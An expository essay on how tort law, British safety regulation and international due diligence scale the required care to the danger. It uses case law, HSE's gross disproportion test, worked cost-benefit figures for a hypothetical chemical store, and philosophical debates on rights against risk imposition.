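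### Skill and the lack of it

Precautions also depend on what a person is able to do, but Porat (2016) observed in *Personalizing Negligence Law* that the legal standard is uniform across the population, "rarely varying with the skills and dangers of each actor". Courts do make exceptions, and those for unusual skill mostly raise the standard.

Dale Cavallino had driven lorries for 31 years when his 65-foot articulated lorry collided with Ronald Dakter's car in the rain at a junction in Wisconsin. A driving instructor testified that an empty trailer takes longer to stop and that drivers should cut their speed by a third on wet roads, which Cavallino had not done. The judge told the jurors to compare him with a reasonable lorry driver with the usual training. They found him 65% at fault and Dakter 35%. Cavallino objected that the instruction had held him to a higher standard because of his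 job.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed in *Dakter v. Cavallino* (2015). It relied partly on section 12 of the Restatement (Third), under which skills or knowledge beyond those of most people are "circumstances to be taken into account". A reasonable person who knows how a lorry handles on a wet road uses that knowledge. The court distinguished this from the rule that people must normally show the skill of a reasonable member of their trade. Under the trade rule, a new lorry driver must drive as competently as a reasonable lorry driver. Under section 12, a veteran who notices dangers that others miss must act on what he notices.

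The law sometimes makes allowances for people with less ability than most. Under the Restatement (Second), excerpted in Open Casebook's *Class 11*, a person with a physical disability must act as a reasonable person with that disability would, but an adult with a mental illness generally gets no allowance. The drafters reasoned, among other things, that people can fake mental illness and that liability encourages guardians to prevent harm.

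Courts have made an exception where someone else has taken on the job of preventing the harm. When a man with Alzheimer's disease pushed a nurse in a secure hospital and broke her leg, New Jersey's highest court held that he owed her no duty of care. He could not control himself, and she knew that he might be violent and had instructions to call security.

English law also requires less of people who did not create the danger. Nolan (2013), in *Varying the Standard of Care in Negligence*, quotes Lord Wilberforce's remark that "less must be expected of the infirm than of the able-bodied". The remark comes from a case about a tree that lightning had set on fire. The landowner had to act, but how much he had to do depended on his health and means.

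The law makes less allowance for someone who chooses a dangerous activity, even at the age of 12. In *Dellwo v. Pearson* (1961), a boy of that age drove a motorboat behind a couple who were trailing a fishing line. His propeller caught the line and broke the wife's fishing reel, and a piece of the reel went through her glasses into her eye. The trial judge told the jurors to compare the boy with other children of his age, ability and experience, which is the usual test for children, and they found in his favour.

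The Minnesota Supreme Court held that children who operate cars, aeroplanes or powerboats must meet the adult standard of care. People who see children throwing balls can expect some carelessness, but they cannot tell whether a child is driving an approaching car, and usually could not protect themselves even if they knew.

Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) has a wider version of this rule that covers any dangerous activity people normally leave to adults. Under the same section, children under five cannot be negligent. Utah's Supreme Court adopted the age rule in 2016, according to the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements. The case involved a four-year-old who threw a toy at his babysitter and blinded her in one eye.

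In these decisions, the courts treat inability as an excuse when danger comes to a person uninvited, as with the burning tree, but much less so when the person brings the danger to others. A child who cannot drive a powerboat safely can leave it at the dock. The same reasoning would apply to a firm too small or inexperienced to run a chemical store safely, because it could have stayed out of the business.

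### When reasonable care is not enough

Some activities injure people even when everyone involved has been careful. The victims receive nothing under negligence law, but under strict liability, whoever carried on the activity must pay for the harm.

The best-known source of strict liability is *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case from the 1860s in which a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Paterson (1994) recounts in *Rylands v Fletcher into Negligence* that Mr Justice Blackburn ruled that anyone who brings something onto their land that is likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril". They have an excuse if the victim caused the escape, and perhaps if an act of God did. In the House of Lords, Lord Cairns later confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, a phrase judges have struggled with ever since.

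American courts have a broader version for "abnormally dangerous" activities. The Lewis & Clark Law School class handout *Strict Liability* reproduces section 20 of the Restatement (Third), which sets two conditions. The activity must carry a foreseeable and highly significant risk of injury or damage even when everyone is reasonably careful, and it must not be in common usage.

The handout gives the example of a farmer who burns off straw after the planting season. Even with every reasonable precaution, about a tenth of such fires escape onto neighbouring land. A farmer who burned straw once a year would therefore set fire to a neighbour's property about once a decade without ever being negligent. Negligence law would leave the neighbours to bear those losses, whereas strict liability would make the farmer pay for them, provided such fires are not common usage.

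In another example, a computer-parts maker in a residential area must occasionally open its bins of toxic waste, and wind may carry the fumes to its neighbours. The firm's products are essential to the economy, and the previous Restatement counted an activity's value as a reason against strict liability. Simmons (2009) notes that the new version drops this factor. Even if the parts are useful enough to justify letting the factory operate, that is hardly a reason to make the neighbours pay for its accidents.

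Strict liability addresses the risk that remains after precautions are taken, so an activity that could cause huge harm may escape it if precautions work well. According to Tort Law's *Reasonable Care Would Have Removed the Danger* (2016), many courts applying the earlier Restatement refused strict liability whenever due care could control the danger. The owner of a chemical storage site near 500 people could then argue that its good tanks made it an ordinary business. A court would have to decide whether a tiny remaining chance of 500 deaths is still a highly significant risk.

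The requirement that an activity be uncommon has less to do with danger. Shavell (2024) argues that courts should abolish it, and that it appears to have been invented in the first Restatement. George Fletcher's theory of reciprocity supports the requirement when the people who share a dangerous activity endanger only one another. But the activity does not become less harmful to outsiders when more people take it up.

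The law on animals requires more care as the danger rises, up to a point beyond which the owner is liable regardless of care. Under the Restatement, the owner of a wild animal is strictly liable for injuries it causes, and so is the owner of any animal known to be abnormally dangerous for its kind. For other domestic animals, the victim must prove negligence, and the care required depends on the character of the animal, according to a Washington State decision in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*.

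### A fire in a Tasmanian cold store

Australia's highest court decided that it did not need the Rylands rule in a case about a fire in Burnie, Tasmania. The company General Jones kept frozen vegetables in cold rooms owned by the port authority. The authority's contractor was welding near cardboard cartons of Isolite, an insulating material that burns fiercely once lit. The cartons caught fire, and the blaze ruined the vegetables.

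In *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones Property Ltd* (1994), five of the seven judges held the authority liable for negligence, not under the Rylands rule. They could find no clear principle in more than a century of decisions about "non-natural" use. Courts had applied the rule to trees, water, gas, electricity, fire and explosives in some cases but not others.

In place of the rule, the majority relied on two features of negligence law. One is that the care the law requires increases with the probability of an accident and the seriousness of the damage. The D.C. Circuit had refused to make a grocer guarantee that nobody would slip on a leaf, but the Australian majority wrote that for a very dangerous substance or activity, reasonable care may become "so stringent as to amount practically to a guarantee of safety".

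The other feature is a duty that the owner or occupier of land cannot pass on to a contractor. Normally, someone who carefully chooses a competent contractor has done enough. But the majority held that people who allow a dangerous activity on their land must also make sure that the contractor takes reasonable care, and are liable if the contractor is careless. The majority reasoned that neighbours depend on whoever controls the land, because they cannot control what happens there and may not even know about it.

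Paterson broadly welcomed the decision but found the test for a dangerous activity somewhat circular, because the stricter duty applies when a reasonable person would think special precautions were necessary, which is roughly what a court is trying to establish. She also thought requiring a near-guarantee of safety could amount to strict liability in practice, because a court that wanted to compensate the victims could usually find a precaution the occupier had missed, or decide that carrying on the activity so close to other people was negligent.

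The two dissenting judges, Brennan and McHugh, wanted to keep the Rylands rule because they believed that neighbours would be less secure without it. Yet they would not have made the authority pay under either rule. General Jones won under the majority's version of negligence and would have lost under the dissenters' version of strict liability. A victim's prospects therefore depend more on how judges define a rule than on whether they call it negligence or strict liability.

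### What the neighbours would receive

Suppose the chemical store leaks and injures people nearby. The table shows who would normally have to pay them, assuming that the store is dangerous enough for the stricter rules to apply:

| What happened | Ordinary negligence | *Burnie* | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner skipped an inspection | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| The owner hired a competent contractor, who was careless | Usually only the contractor | Owner and contractor | Owner, and the contractor if negligent |
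| Everyone took reasonable care | Nobody | Nobody, but the court may expect almost perfect care | Owner |
| The neighbours cannot prove that the leak made them ill | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The greatest difference is in the third row. Under strict liability, the neighbours do not have to find out what went wrong inside the store, where the owner holds most of the evidence. Under *Burnie*, they still have to prove that somebody was careless, although this is easier when the standard is so high. Paterson points out that South African and Scottish courts reach results similar to *Rylands* partly by readily presuming fault when something dangerous escapes.

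Strict liability does not guarantee victims full compensation. When Maine's highest court adopted it for blasting, in a case that Open Casebook reproduces, the homeowners still had to show that the explosions had damaged their property. Under section 25 of the Restatement (Third), careless victims also receive less.

The choice of rule can also affect where the store operates. Suppose that after every reasonable precaution, the store near 500 people still has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of the £1 billion accident. The expected loss is £1 million a year. Under negligence law the neighbours bear that loss, so the owner may find the site profitable even if an empty site would cost only £100,000 a year more. Under strict liability, an owner who could pay for the accident would save money by moving, which would make the 500 people safer even though the law had not ordered any extra precaution.

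### The diligence of states

Governments face a similar problem when activities on their territory could harm people in another country. A chemical plant that is legal in its own country can still poison a river that flows into another. International law generally requires the government to use "due diligence", which means making a serious effort to prevent the harm through rules, permits and enforcement, but not necessarily succeeding every time.

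The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and clarifies international law, set out this duty in its *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). The preamble states that governments' freedom to permit activities on their territory "is not unlimited". The articles, which have never become a treaty, cover both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. As in *Bolton v Stone*, a small chance of harm may be too large to ignore if the consequences would be grave enough.

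Under the International Law Commission's (2001) commentary on the articles, the diligence required of a government is proportional to the risk. Governments must take much more care in making policy on extremely hazardous activities and enforce it much more vigorously. The commission accepted that a government's wealth affects what others can expect of it, but poverty does not exempt any government from the duty altogether.

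Due diligence, like negligence, does not cover harm that occurs despite due care. An introductory note by the United Nations describes this problem for lawful activities, and in 2006 the commission adopted separate principles on who should bear such losses. They call on governments to make sure that victims receive prompt and adequate compensation, normally by making the operator of the activity liable without proof of fault. The operator's liability is much closer to the Rylands rule than the government's duty of diligence is.

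In a 2011 advisory opinion on deep-sea mining, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that due diligence "has to be more severe for the riskier activities". Companies that want to mine the international seabed need a state to sponsor them, and the opinion covered what those sponsors owe. Looking for minerals is usually less risky than exploring a deposit in detail, which is less risky than mining it, so a sponsor must do more at each stage.

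The chamber did not allow poorer sponsors a general reduction in their obligations, because it feared that companies would otherwise register in whichever country had the weakest rules. This resembles the decision about the boy in the motorboat, since sponsoring a mine is also voluntary. The chamber also accepted that damage might go uncompensated if a sponsor had been diligent and the company could not pay in full, and suggested a trust fund to cover such losses.

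Two more advisory opinions have since dealt with climate change. In 2024 the full tribunal decided that states must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control marine pollution from greenhouse gas emissions. It said the standard of diligence is stringent because the emissions create high risks of serious and irreversible harm to the sea, and that the standard could be even stricter for pollution that affects other states. In 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, also called for stringent diligence in preventing significant harm to the climate.

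Both courts allowed for differences in what states can do. This is easier to justify for greenhouse gas emissions than for seabed mining, because a poor country can decline to sponsor a mine but cannot simply stop emitting. Neither court calculated how much any particular state must cut its emissions.

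## How steeply should care rise with the harm at stake?

Judges mostly agree that more danger calls for more care, but they seldom put a figure on how much more. The proportional account provides a way to calculate one. It requires whoever creates a danger to keep adding precautions until the next one would cost more than it saves.

### A barge with nobody aboard

The best-known formula for this comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit decision about a barge accident in New York harbour. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges moored outside it. A tug came to fetch a barge from the next pier, and two men from the tug boarded the *Anna C* to check and readjust its lines. Soon afterwards the lines gave way in a strong wind, and all six barges drifted off. The *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller made a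 hole near the barge's bottom, and sank.

Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, who was employed to look after it, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and later invented a story to explain his absence. The tug's owner and the company that had hired the tug therefore argued that the barge's owner, the Conners Company, should bear part of the loss.

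Judge Learned Hand found no general rule about absent bargees in the earlier cases, and thought there could not be one. An owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. A storm or a crowded harbour increases the danger. Hand also wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", so the burden includes the time the bargee would have to spend aboard.

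The court held only that Conners should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless he had an excuse for being away. The company recovered all of its losses from the collision, which a bargee could not have prevented, but had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

Hand put no numbers into his formula. According to *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'*, he mentioned the test in only eleven opinions, never used it to decide whether someone had been negligent, and more or less abandoned it in 1949. It became famous largely because Richard Posner, then a law professor, claimed that it captured an economic logic judges had long followed without stating it. The formula is therefore poor evidence of how courts decide cases, but it is still the clearest statement of the proportional account.

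### The next pound

Feldman and Kim (2002), in *The Hand Rule And United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, asked whether Hand's original rule would give people the right incentives to take efficient precautions. Read literally, it might not, because few precautions remove a danger completely. Suppose a £3,000 alarm would cut the chance of a £1 million fire from 1% to 0.8%. The expected harm without the alarm is £10,000, so the literal rule would require the alarm, even though the alarm would prevent only £2,000 of that harm.

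*Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* avoids this mistake by reading P as the amount by which a precaution reduces the probability of injury. Pandya, in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, likewise defines a precaution's benefit as the reduction in expected accident costs. The alarm fails the test under either definition.

Most owners have to decide how much care to take, as well as whether to buy a single device. Harvard's *Legal Theory* uses two curves to show that each further unit of care costs more and prevents less harm. The owner should therefore keep adding precautions until the next pound spent prevents only a pound of expected harm, because the combined cost of precautions and accidents is lowest at that point.

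### What the store's owner should spend

Suppose that about £350,000 a year of precautions halves the chemical store's 10% yearly chance of an accident, another £350,000 halves it again, and so on. If the owner spends c million pounds a year, the yearly probability of an accident is

p = 0.1 × e^(−2c)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. If an accident would cause a loss of H million pounds, the total yearly cost in millions, counting both precautions and expected harm, is

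c + 0.1 × H × e^(−2c)

An extra pound of spending reduces the expected harm by 0.2 × H × e^(−2c) pounds. Setting that equal to one pound and solving for c gives the best level of spending:

c = ln(0.2H) / 2

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the three possible sites, the results are:

| Neighbours within reach | Loss in an accident | Best spending, per year | Chance of an accident, per year | Expected harm, per year |
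|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | £10 million | £0.35 million | 1 in 20 | £0.5 million |
| 50 | £100 million | £1.50 million | 1 in 200 | £0.5 million |
| 500 | £1 billion | £2.65 million | 1 in 2,000 | £0.5 million |

The store near 500 people must be a hundred times as reliable as the store near five, but its owner spends less than eight times as much. Each tenfold rise in the possible loss adds the same £1.15 million a year, the cost of making an accident ten times less likely. The remaining expected harm is the same at every store.

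This gentle slope depends on how well precautions work. Suppose instead that extra spending on them quickly becomes less effective, so that the yearly probability of an accident is 0.1 / (1 + c). The best amount to spend is then nothing at the smallest site, about £2.2 million at the middle one and £9 million at the largest, where the yearly chance of an accident would still be 1 in 100. The owner would spend far more than before and still leave the neighbours in far more danger. Moving the store or closing it might then be the cheapest precaution. So the proportional account doesn't set a single rate at which care should rise, even when everyone agrees on the size of the harm.

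### Two neighbours

Under the original assumptions, the best amount to spend on precautions is zero when the possible loss is £5 million or less. If each death counts as £2 million, an owner with only two neighbours could cause a loss of £4 million. The first pound spent on precautions would prevent 80 pence of expected harm, so the owner owes the neighbours no precautions, even though each has a 1-in-10 chance of dying every year.

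With a higher money value for a life, the formula would protect these two neighbours, but a lone neighbour would need a value above £5 million, and more expensive precautions would require a higher value still. Balancing can show how much more care a larger danger deserves, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum. That requires something else, such as a numerical limit on each person's risk.

In British workplaces, much of the minimum protection owed to others comes from established good practice. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says that most of its judgements probably involve comparing what a firm does with good practice, and that firms rarely need to weigh everyday risks explicitly. A firm can't use a cost-benefit analysis to justify departing from good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective.

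### Gross disproportion

British safety law also weighs risk against the burden of precautions, but deliberately favours safety. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered whether it was "reasonably practicable" to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner could refuse the precaution only by showing that the sacrifice was in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

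A precaution can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than it saves. *Edwards* also puts the burden of proof on the owner, who has to show that more care would have been grossly disproportionate. In negligence, the person suing normally has to show that the defendant took too little care.

Firms with this duty must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

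The second example leaves out the probability of the explosion, so it is less obvious than it looks. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* values preventing a death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices. If the explosion had a 1-in-100,000 chance each year and the plant had a life of 25 years, preventing those deaths would be worth about £50,000, a twentieth of the cost of a £1 million precaution.

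A large potential for harm can produce a small duty if the accident is unlikely enough. In the checklist's worked example, which uses the same probability and plant life, an explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. HSE then multiplies this benefit by a disproportion factor to set the most an owner can be required to spend on a precaution. With a factor of 10, the owner might have to spend up to about £93,000, or less than £4,000 a year over the plant's life.

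Nobody has settled how large the factor should be. In *Edwards*, Lord Justice Tucker said that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should receive. HSE concludes that the factor should grow with the risk, but acknowledges that it has no algorithm for setting the number and that there is no authoritative case law on the question. Its rules of thumb, which go back to its submission to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, are a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

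For major industrial hazards, HSE tells inspectors to use a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, where the risk is already close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 where it borders on unacceptable. In between, they use professional judgement. But the checklist describes a factor above 10 as unlikely for its exploding plant. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a document on major accident hazards that HSE has since withdrawn, described 10 as a value someone had "suggested" and said it was still unclear how the factor changes with risk.

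### A factor of 10 at the store

With a factor of 10, the store's owner must keep spending until the next pound prevents only 10 pence of expected harm. The best spending becomes ln(2H) / 2:

| Neighbours within reach | Spending without the factor | Spending with a factor of 10 | Chance of an accident with the factor, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | £0.35 million | £1.50 million | 1 in 200 |
| 50 | £1.50 million | £2.65 million | 1 in 2,000 |
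| 500 | £2.65 million | £3.80 million | 1 in 20,000 |

The factor adds £1.15 million a year at every site, makes an accident a tenth as likely, and cuts the remaining expected harm from £500,000 to £50,000. Because it adds the same amount at each site, it does not make care rise more steeply from one site to the next.

If the factor grows with the danger of the store, the remaining expected harm falls as the danger rises. With a factor of 2 at the smallest site, 5 at the middle one and 10 at the largest, the owner would spend £0.69 million, £2.30 million and £3.80 million. The remaining expected harm would be £250,000 a year at the smallest site and £50,000 at the largest.

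A factor of 10 also helps people with few neighbours, because the best spending is then zero only for losses of £0.5 million or less. Someone living alone beside the store would get about £0.69 million of precautions a year but would still have a 1-in-40 annual chance of dying, which few people would call adequate protection.

### Whether to keep the bias

Some British judges and officials think the bias goes too far. The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) concerned knitting workers who had lost some of their hearing. The law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk* reports that the judgment described the gross disproportion test as "an unjustified gloss" on a law that requires employers to do only what is reasonably practicable. In November 2025, a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended asking what is proportionate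 instead.

In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for nuclear employers. They intended to do this by the end of 2026 and said they would keep the existing level of protection. In September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that only 10 of the 47 recommendations in the taskforce's wider programme had progressed significantly. Gross disproportion was still the usual test in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's October 2025 guidance, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*.

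The strongest reason to reduce the factor is that the money could save lives elsewhere. At a factor of 10, the store's owner may pay up to £20 million to prevent one more death, although the calculation values preventing that death at £2 million. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends more consistent values across government because resources are limited, and predicts that this would increase protection in some areas and reduce it where the costs are too high.

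That makes sense for a ministry that can move money between safety programmes. It is less persuasive for a private firm. If the owner of the store spends £1.15 million less on alarms, the owner will probably keep the money rather than give it to a hospital, and the neighbours will face ten times the risk.

### A firm that cannot afford it

When HSE applies the disproportion test, it does not consider a firm's size or whether the firm can afford a precaution, because it says it must offer firms a level playing field. A struggling company beside 500 homes therefore has to spend as much as a rich one would there, and the rich one does not owe extra precautions just because it has more money.

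ONR applies the same standard to nuclear operators regardless of their size or resources, though problems with priorities or with the means to do the work can sometimes count as part of the "time" or "trouble" involved.

HSE does count costs that come from the plant itself. Adding a safety system to an old plant may cost more than building it into a new one, and it may protect people for fewer years. HSE therefore accepts that an old plant can be more dangerous than a similar new one and still comply with the law. This is consistent with balancing cost against protection, but the old plant's neighbours get less protection for reasons that have nothing to do with them.

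### Ten deaths in one accident

HSE also thinks the factor should reflect the chance of killing many people at once, because it says society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one person each. It offers no evidence for this, and even if society does have this aversion, that would not show that safety rules should follow it.

Suppose a regulator did follow it, and weighted an accident by the number of deaths raised to the power of 1.5. Ten deaths together would then count as about 32 separate deaths. If the regulator could prevent either one accident that would kill ten people or 31 accidents that would each kill one, but not both, it would have to prevent the single accident, and 21 more people would die than if it had prevented the others. Each person killed in the smaller accidents would lose as much as a victim of the larger one.

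At the store, this weighting would add £1.73 million a year for every tenfold rise in the number of neighbours, instead of £1.15 million. HSE's position has been inconsistent. In now-withdrawn guidance, HSE reported that recent research had questioned explicit mathematical weightings of this kind, and told inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths.

There are better reasons to give large accidents more weight than their death tolls alone would justify. One explosion may overwhelm the local hospital or kill most of a street. HSE also mentions the loss of public confidence in safety arrangements and in the regulator. An analyst can include these real losses in H, but they don't change the best level of spending much unless they are enormous. Doubling the loss from an accident at the store would add only about £350,000 a year.

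The spread of possible losses also matters. Markovits, in *Tort-Related Risk Costs and the Hand Formula for Negligence*, notes that the standard formula counts only the average loss, although precautions can also make losses more or less variable. A steady loss of £500,000 a year is easier to plan for than a 1-in-2,000 chance each year of losing £1 billion, though the average is the same. Ten separate fatal accidents also give the owner a chance to correct the fault after the first, unlike a single explosion that kills ten people. These differences justify some extra care against disasters, but they don't support a fixed formula for multiplying deaths.

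### Who is left with the risk

At the best level of spending, someone living near the largest store has a 1-in-2,000 chance of dying each year, while someone living near the smallest has a 1-in-20 chance. Balancing treats the two results as equally good because the expected harm is £500,000 at each site. The person near the smallest store faces a hundred times the risk only because fewer people live nearby.

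A uniform factor of 10 leaves that ratio unchanged. A factor that grew only with the number of people at risk would make it worse. If the factor were 2 at the smallest site and 10 at the largest, the chances would be 1 in 40 and 1 in 20,000. HSE partly avoids this problem by also raising the factor when the risk to any individual is high, which would justify a factor of 10 at all three sites.

The costs and savings also go to different people, because under negligence law the neighbours bear the £500,000 a year of expected harm that remains after efficient precautions. This is the externalization that *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* refers to in its title.

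Strict liability would move that loss to the owner without changing the best level of care. An owner who had to pay for every accident in full would try to minimise the cost of precautions plus damages, which is the same sum as before. But damages can't compensate the person who dies, and some philosophers argue that it is wrong to impose certain risks, whatever others gain from them.

### Probabilities nobody has

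All these calculations assume that the owner knows how likely an accident is. According to HSE, estimates of how often a major accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Suppose engineers at the largest store think the chance of an accident without precautions is 1 in 100 a year, when it is really 1 in 10. They recommend spending £1.50 million. The chance of an accident is then 1 in 200 instead of the 1 in 2,000 they expect, and the expected harm is £5 million a year. Counting both precautions and harm, the mistake costs £3.35 million a year. If they instead expect an accident every year without precautions, they recommend spending £3.80 million, and the mistake costs only £0.70 million a year.

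Taking too little care is therefore nearly five times as costly as taking too much. The same is true with 50 neighbours, but with only five the reverse is true, as underestimating the danger costs about £0.15 million and overestimating it costs £0.70 million. Even someone who cares only about total costs therefore has good reason to use a factor that grows with the possible loss. HSE similarly argues that errors cause more unexpected death and injury as the risk rises, and adds that the uncertainty is usually greatest for rare, severe accidents.

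A factor of 10 has the same effect on spending as assuming an accident is ten times more likely. An analyst who has already used a cautious probability should therefore be careful about adding a large factor, because that could count the same uncertainty twice. HSE's inspectors may double-count to some extent, since they apply their factors to "cautious best estimates".

HSE's checklist adds another margin for uncertainty. If an input could be wrong by a factor of three, a cost slightly above the limit does not give the owner a compelling case for refusing a precaution. For the exploding plant, the owner would have a compelling case only if the precaution cost more than about £280,000, three times the original limit.

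This works only if someone can say roughly how wrong the estimate might be. For a new process with no accident record, some experts might put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and others at 1 in a million. With 500 neighbours, the first figure would justify spending £350,000 a year on the store, and the second would justify spending nothing.

HSE does not expect the calculation to settle such cases. If there is good reason to think that serious harm could occur, and the evidence is too uncertain to rule out a precaution on grounds of cost, HSE applies the precautionary principle and expects firms to adopt measures that seem reasonable. The most useful questions are then the two at the centre of ONR's test: what more could the operator do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it be done?

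## Is there a risk that no benefit can justify imposing?

When the chemical store had only two neighbours, the cost-benefit calculation required no precautions from its owner, although each neighbour had a 1-in-10 chance of dying every year. Many people would object that nobody may put another person in that much danger, however expensive the alternative. This objection is the threshold account's reason for limiting the risk one person may impose on another, whatever the benefit.

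Refusing to impose a risk on someone, whatever the benefit, can lead to more deaths overall. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes a serious gas leak at a chemical factory. Whoever is in charge can send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 people nearby a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. Hansson thought a rational person might still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. Anyone who agrees accepts about nine more deaths on average (10 instead of 0.9), so they need a strong justification for the right.

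### The right not to be put at risk

Suppose a woman puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping man's head and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire, and he never finds out. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, argues that she has still infringed his rights. No amount of pleasure could justify what she did, a bystander could have used force to stop her, and the state could punish her. Since she did him no harm, the right she infringed seems to be a right not to be put at risk.

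Taken literally, this right forbids almost everything, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis. Making toast carries a chance, which Smith puts at around one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Morgan-Knapp (2015) points out in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* that even going to bed puts others at some risk, because you might sleep through a telemarketer's call, and the telemarketer might then go home early and be struck by lightning.

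An obvious repair is to give people a right only against high risks, meaning those where the chance of harm is above a certain level, *t*. If *t* were 1 in 500,000, ordinary Russian roulette would exceed it and making toast would fall well below it.

It is unclear why a right should apply only above a minimum probability of harm. Robert Nozick, who raised the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), noticed that rights usually have no minimum size of harm, since stealing even a penny or a pin from someone violates their rights. Hansson concluded that a theory of rights has no method for finding *t*, so the number would have to come from outside the theory.

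### One loaded revolver among 100,000

Suppose the woman now has 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, and only one of the 600,000 chambers holds a bullet. She picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at the sleeping man. His chance of dying is 1 in 600,000, which is below the limit of 1 in 500,000, so she has not infringed the right.

Smith finds this hard to believe, because her action still looks like an infringement of his rights. She still can't justify it by saying she enjoyed it, and a bystander may still stop her by force. Lowering *t* doesn't help, because she can always buy more revolvers, until she endangers the man less than his neighbour's toaster does.

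The example is strong evidence that amusement cannot excuse this risk, but much weaker evidence that nothing could. If firing the gun were the only way to save a town, many people would accept a 1-in-600,000 risk to one sleeping man. The example therefore supports limiting the reasons that can excuse a risk more than it supports setting an amount of risk that no reason can excuse.

### The pond and the river

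A limit on each person's risk has a more serious problem when an agent endangers many people at once. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, imagined a man who wants to get rid of a toxic chemical without paying for safe disposal. He can dump it in a pond he shares with one neighbour or in a river with a million people downstream. In Smith's version, the pond gives the neighbour a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm, and the river gives each person downstream a chance of one in a million. (McCarthy's own pond was less dangerous, at 1 in 100,000, but the problem is the same.)

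| | Pond | River |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Risk to each person | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance that at least one person comes to harm | 0.1% | About 63% |
| Expected number of people harmed | 0.001 | 1 |
| Is each person's risk below 1 in 500,000? | No | Yes |

If a million people each face an independent one-in-a-million risk, the chance that at least one of them is harmed is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. (Smith prints 64%.) Under the limit, dumping the chemical in the pond infringes the neighbour's right, but dumping it in the river infringes nobody's. The man should apparently choose the river, even though that would harm a thousand times as many people on average.

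A limit of this kind does not tighten as an agent affects more people, so a carmaker with 10 million buyers faces the same limit as one with 1,000. The Dutch flood ceiling would have the same shortcoming without the stricter rules that supplement it.

The limit also treats an independent one-in-a-million risk to each of a million people downstream the same as a one-in-a-million chance of poisoning the whole river. The expected number of victims is one in both cases, but in the second, a single accident could harm a million people.

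### A right that every risk infringes

McCarthy argued that every risk, however small, infringes a right, but that an infringement can be permissible. If someone suddenly falls ill, they may take a life-saving dose of a drug from an absent neighbour's large supply. The neighbour still has a right to the drug, which explains why the patient owes compensation afterwards. Whether taking it is permissible depends on how much good it does and how much worse off it leaves the owner. Taking it for mild pleasure would be wrong, and so would taking it if the neighbour needed it to survive.

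To apply this to risk, McCarthy measured the burden on the person at risk as expected harm. Making toast needs very little justification. Speeding needs much more, such as having a critically injured passenger. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation is so serious that no amount of good would normally justify it, except in cases such as self-defence.

Most of this scale is close to the proportional account but favours the person at risk, and at the top there is something like an absolute limit. McCarthy thought that the benefit probably had to be much greater than the burden, which is similar to the British gross disproportion test. He also suggested that at least one person might have to gain more than the person at risk loses, which would stop an agent from justifying a grave danger by adding up trivial pleasures.

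McCarthy's view handles the river case better than a limit on risk does. Dumping the chemical in the river infringes a million rights, while dumping it in the pond infringes only one. McCarthy thought the million rights could somehow combine into a stronger reason against dumping, though he conceded that the subject of adding up rights is "notoriously unclear".

Critics reply that this trivialises rights. If a man infringes all his neighbours' rights whenever he makes toast, yet does nothing wrong, then having a right means little. McCarthy had two answers. He suspected that people take risks too lightly, including tiny risks to huge numbers of people, and that recognising the right might make them more careful. He also distinguished a theory that explains which actions are permissible from the language people should use in public arguments, so a philosopher could count making toast as an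 infringement without advising anyone to complain about it.

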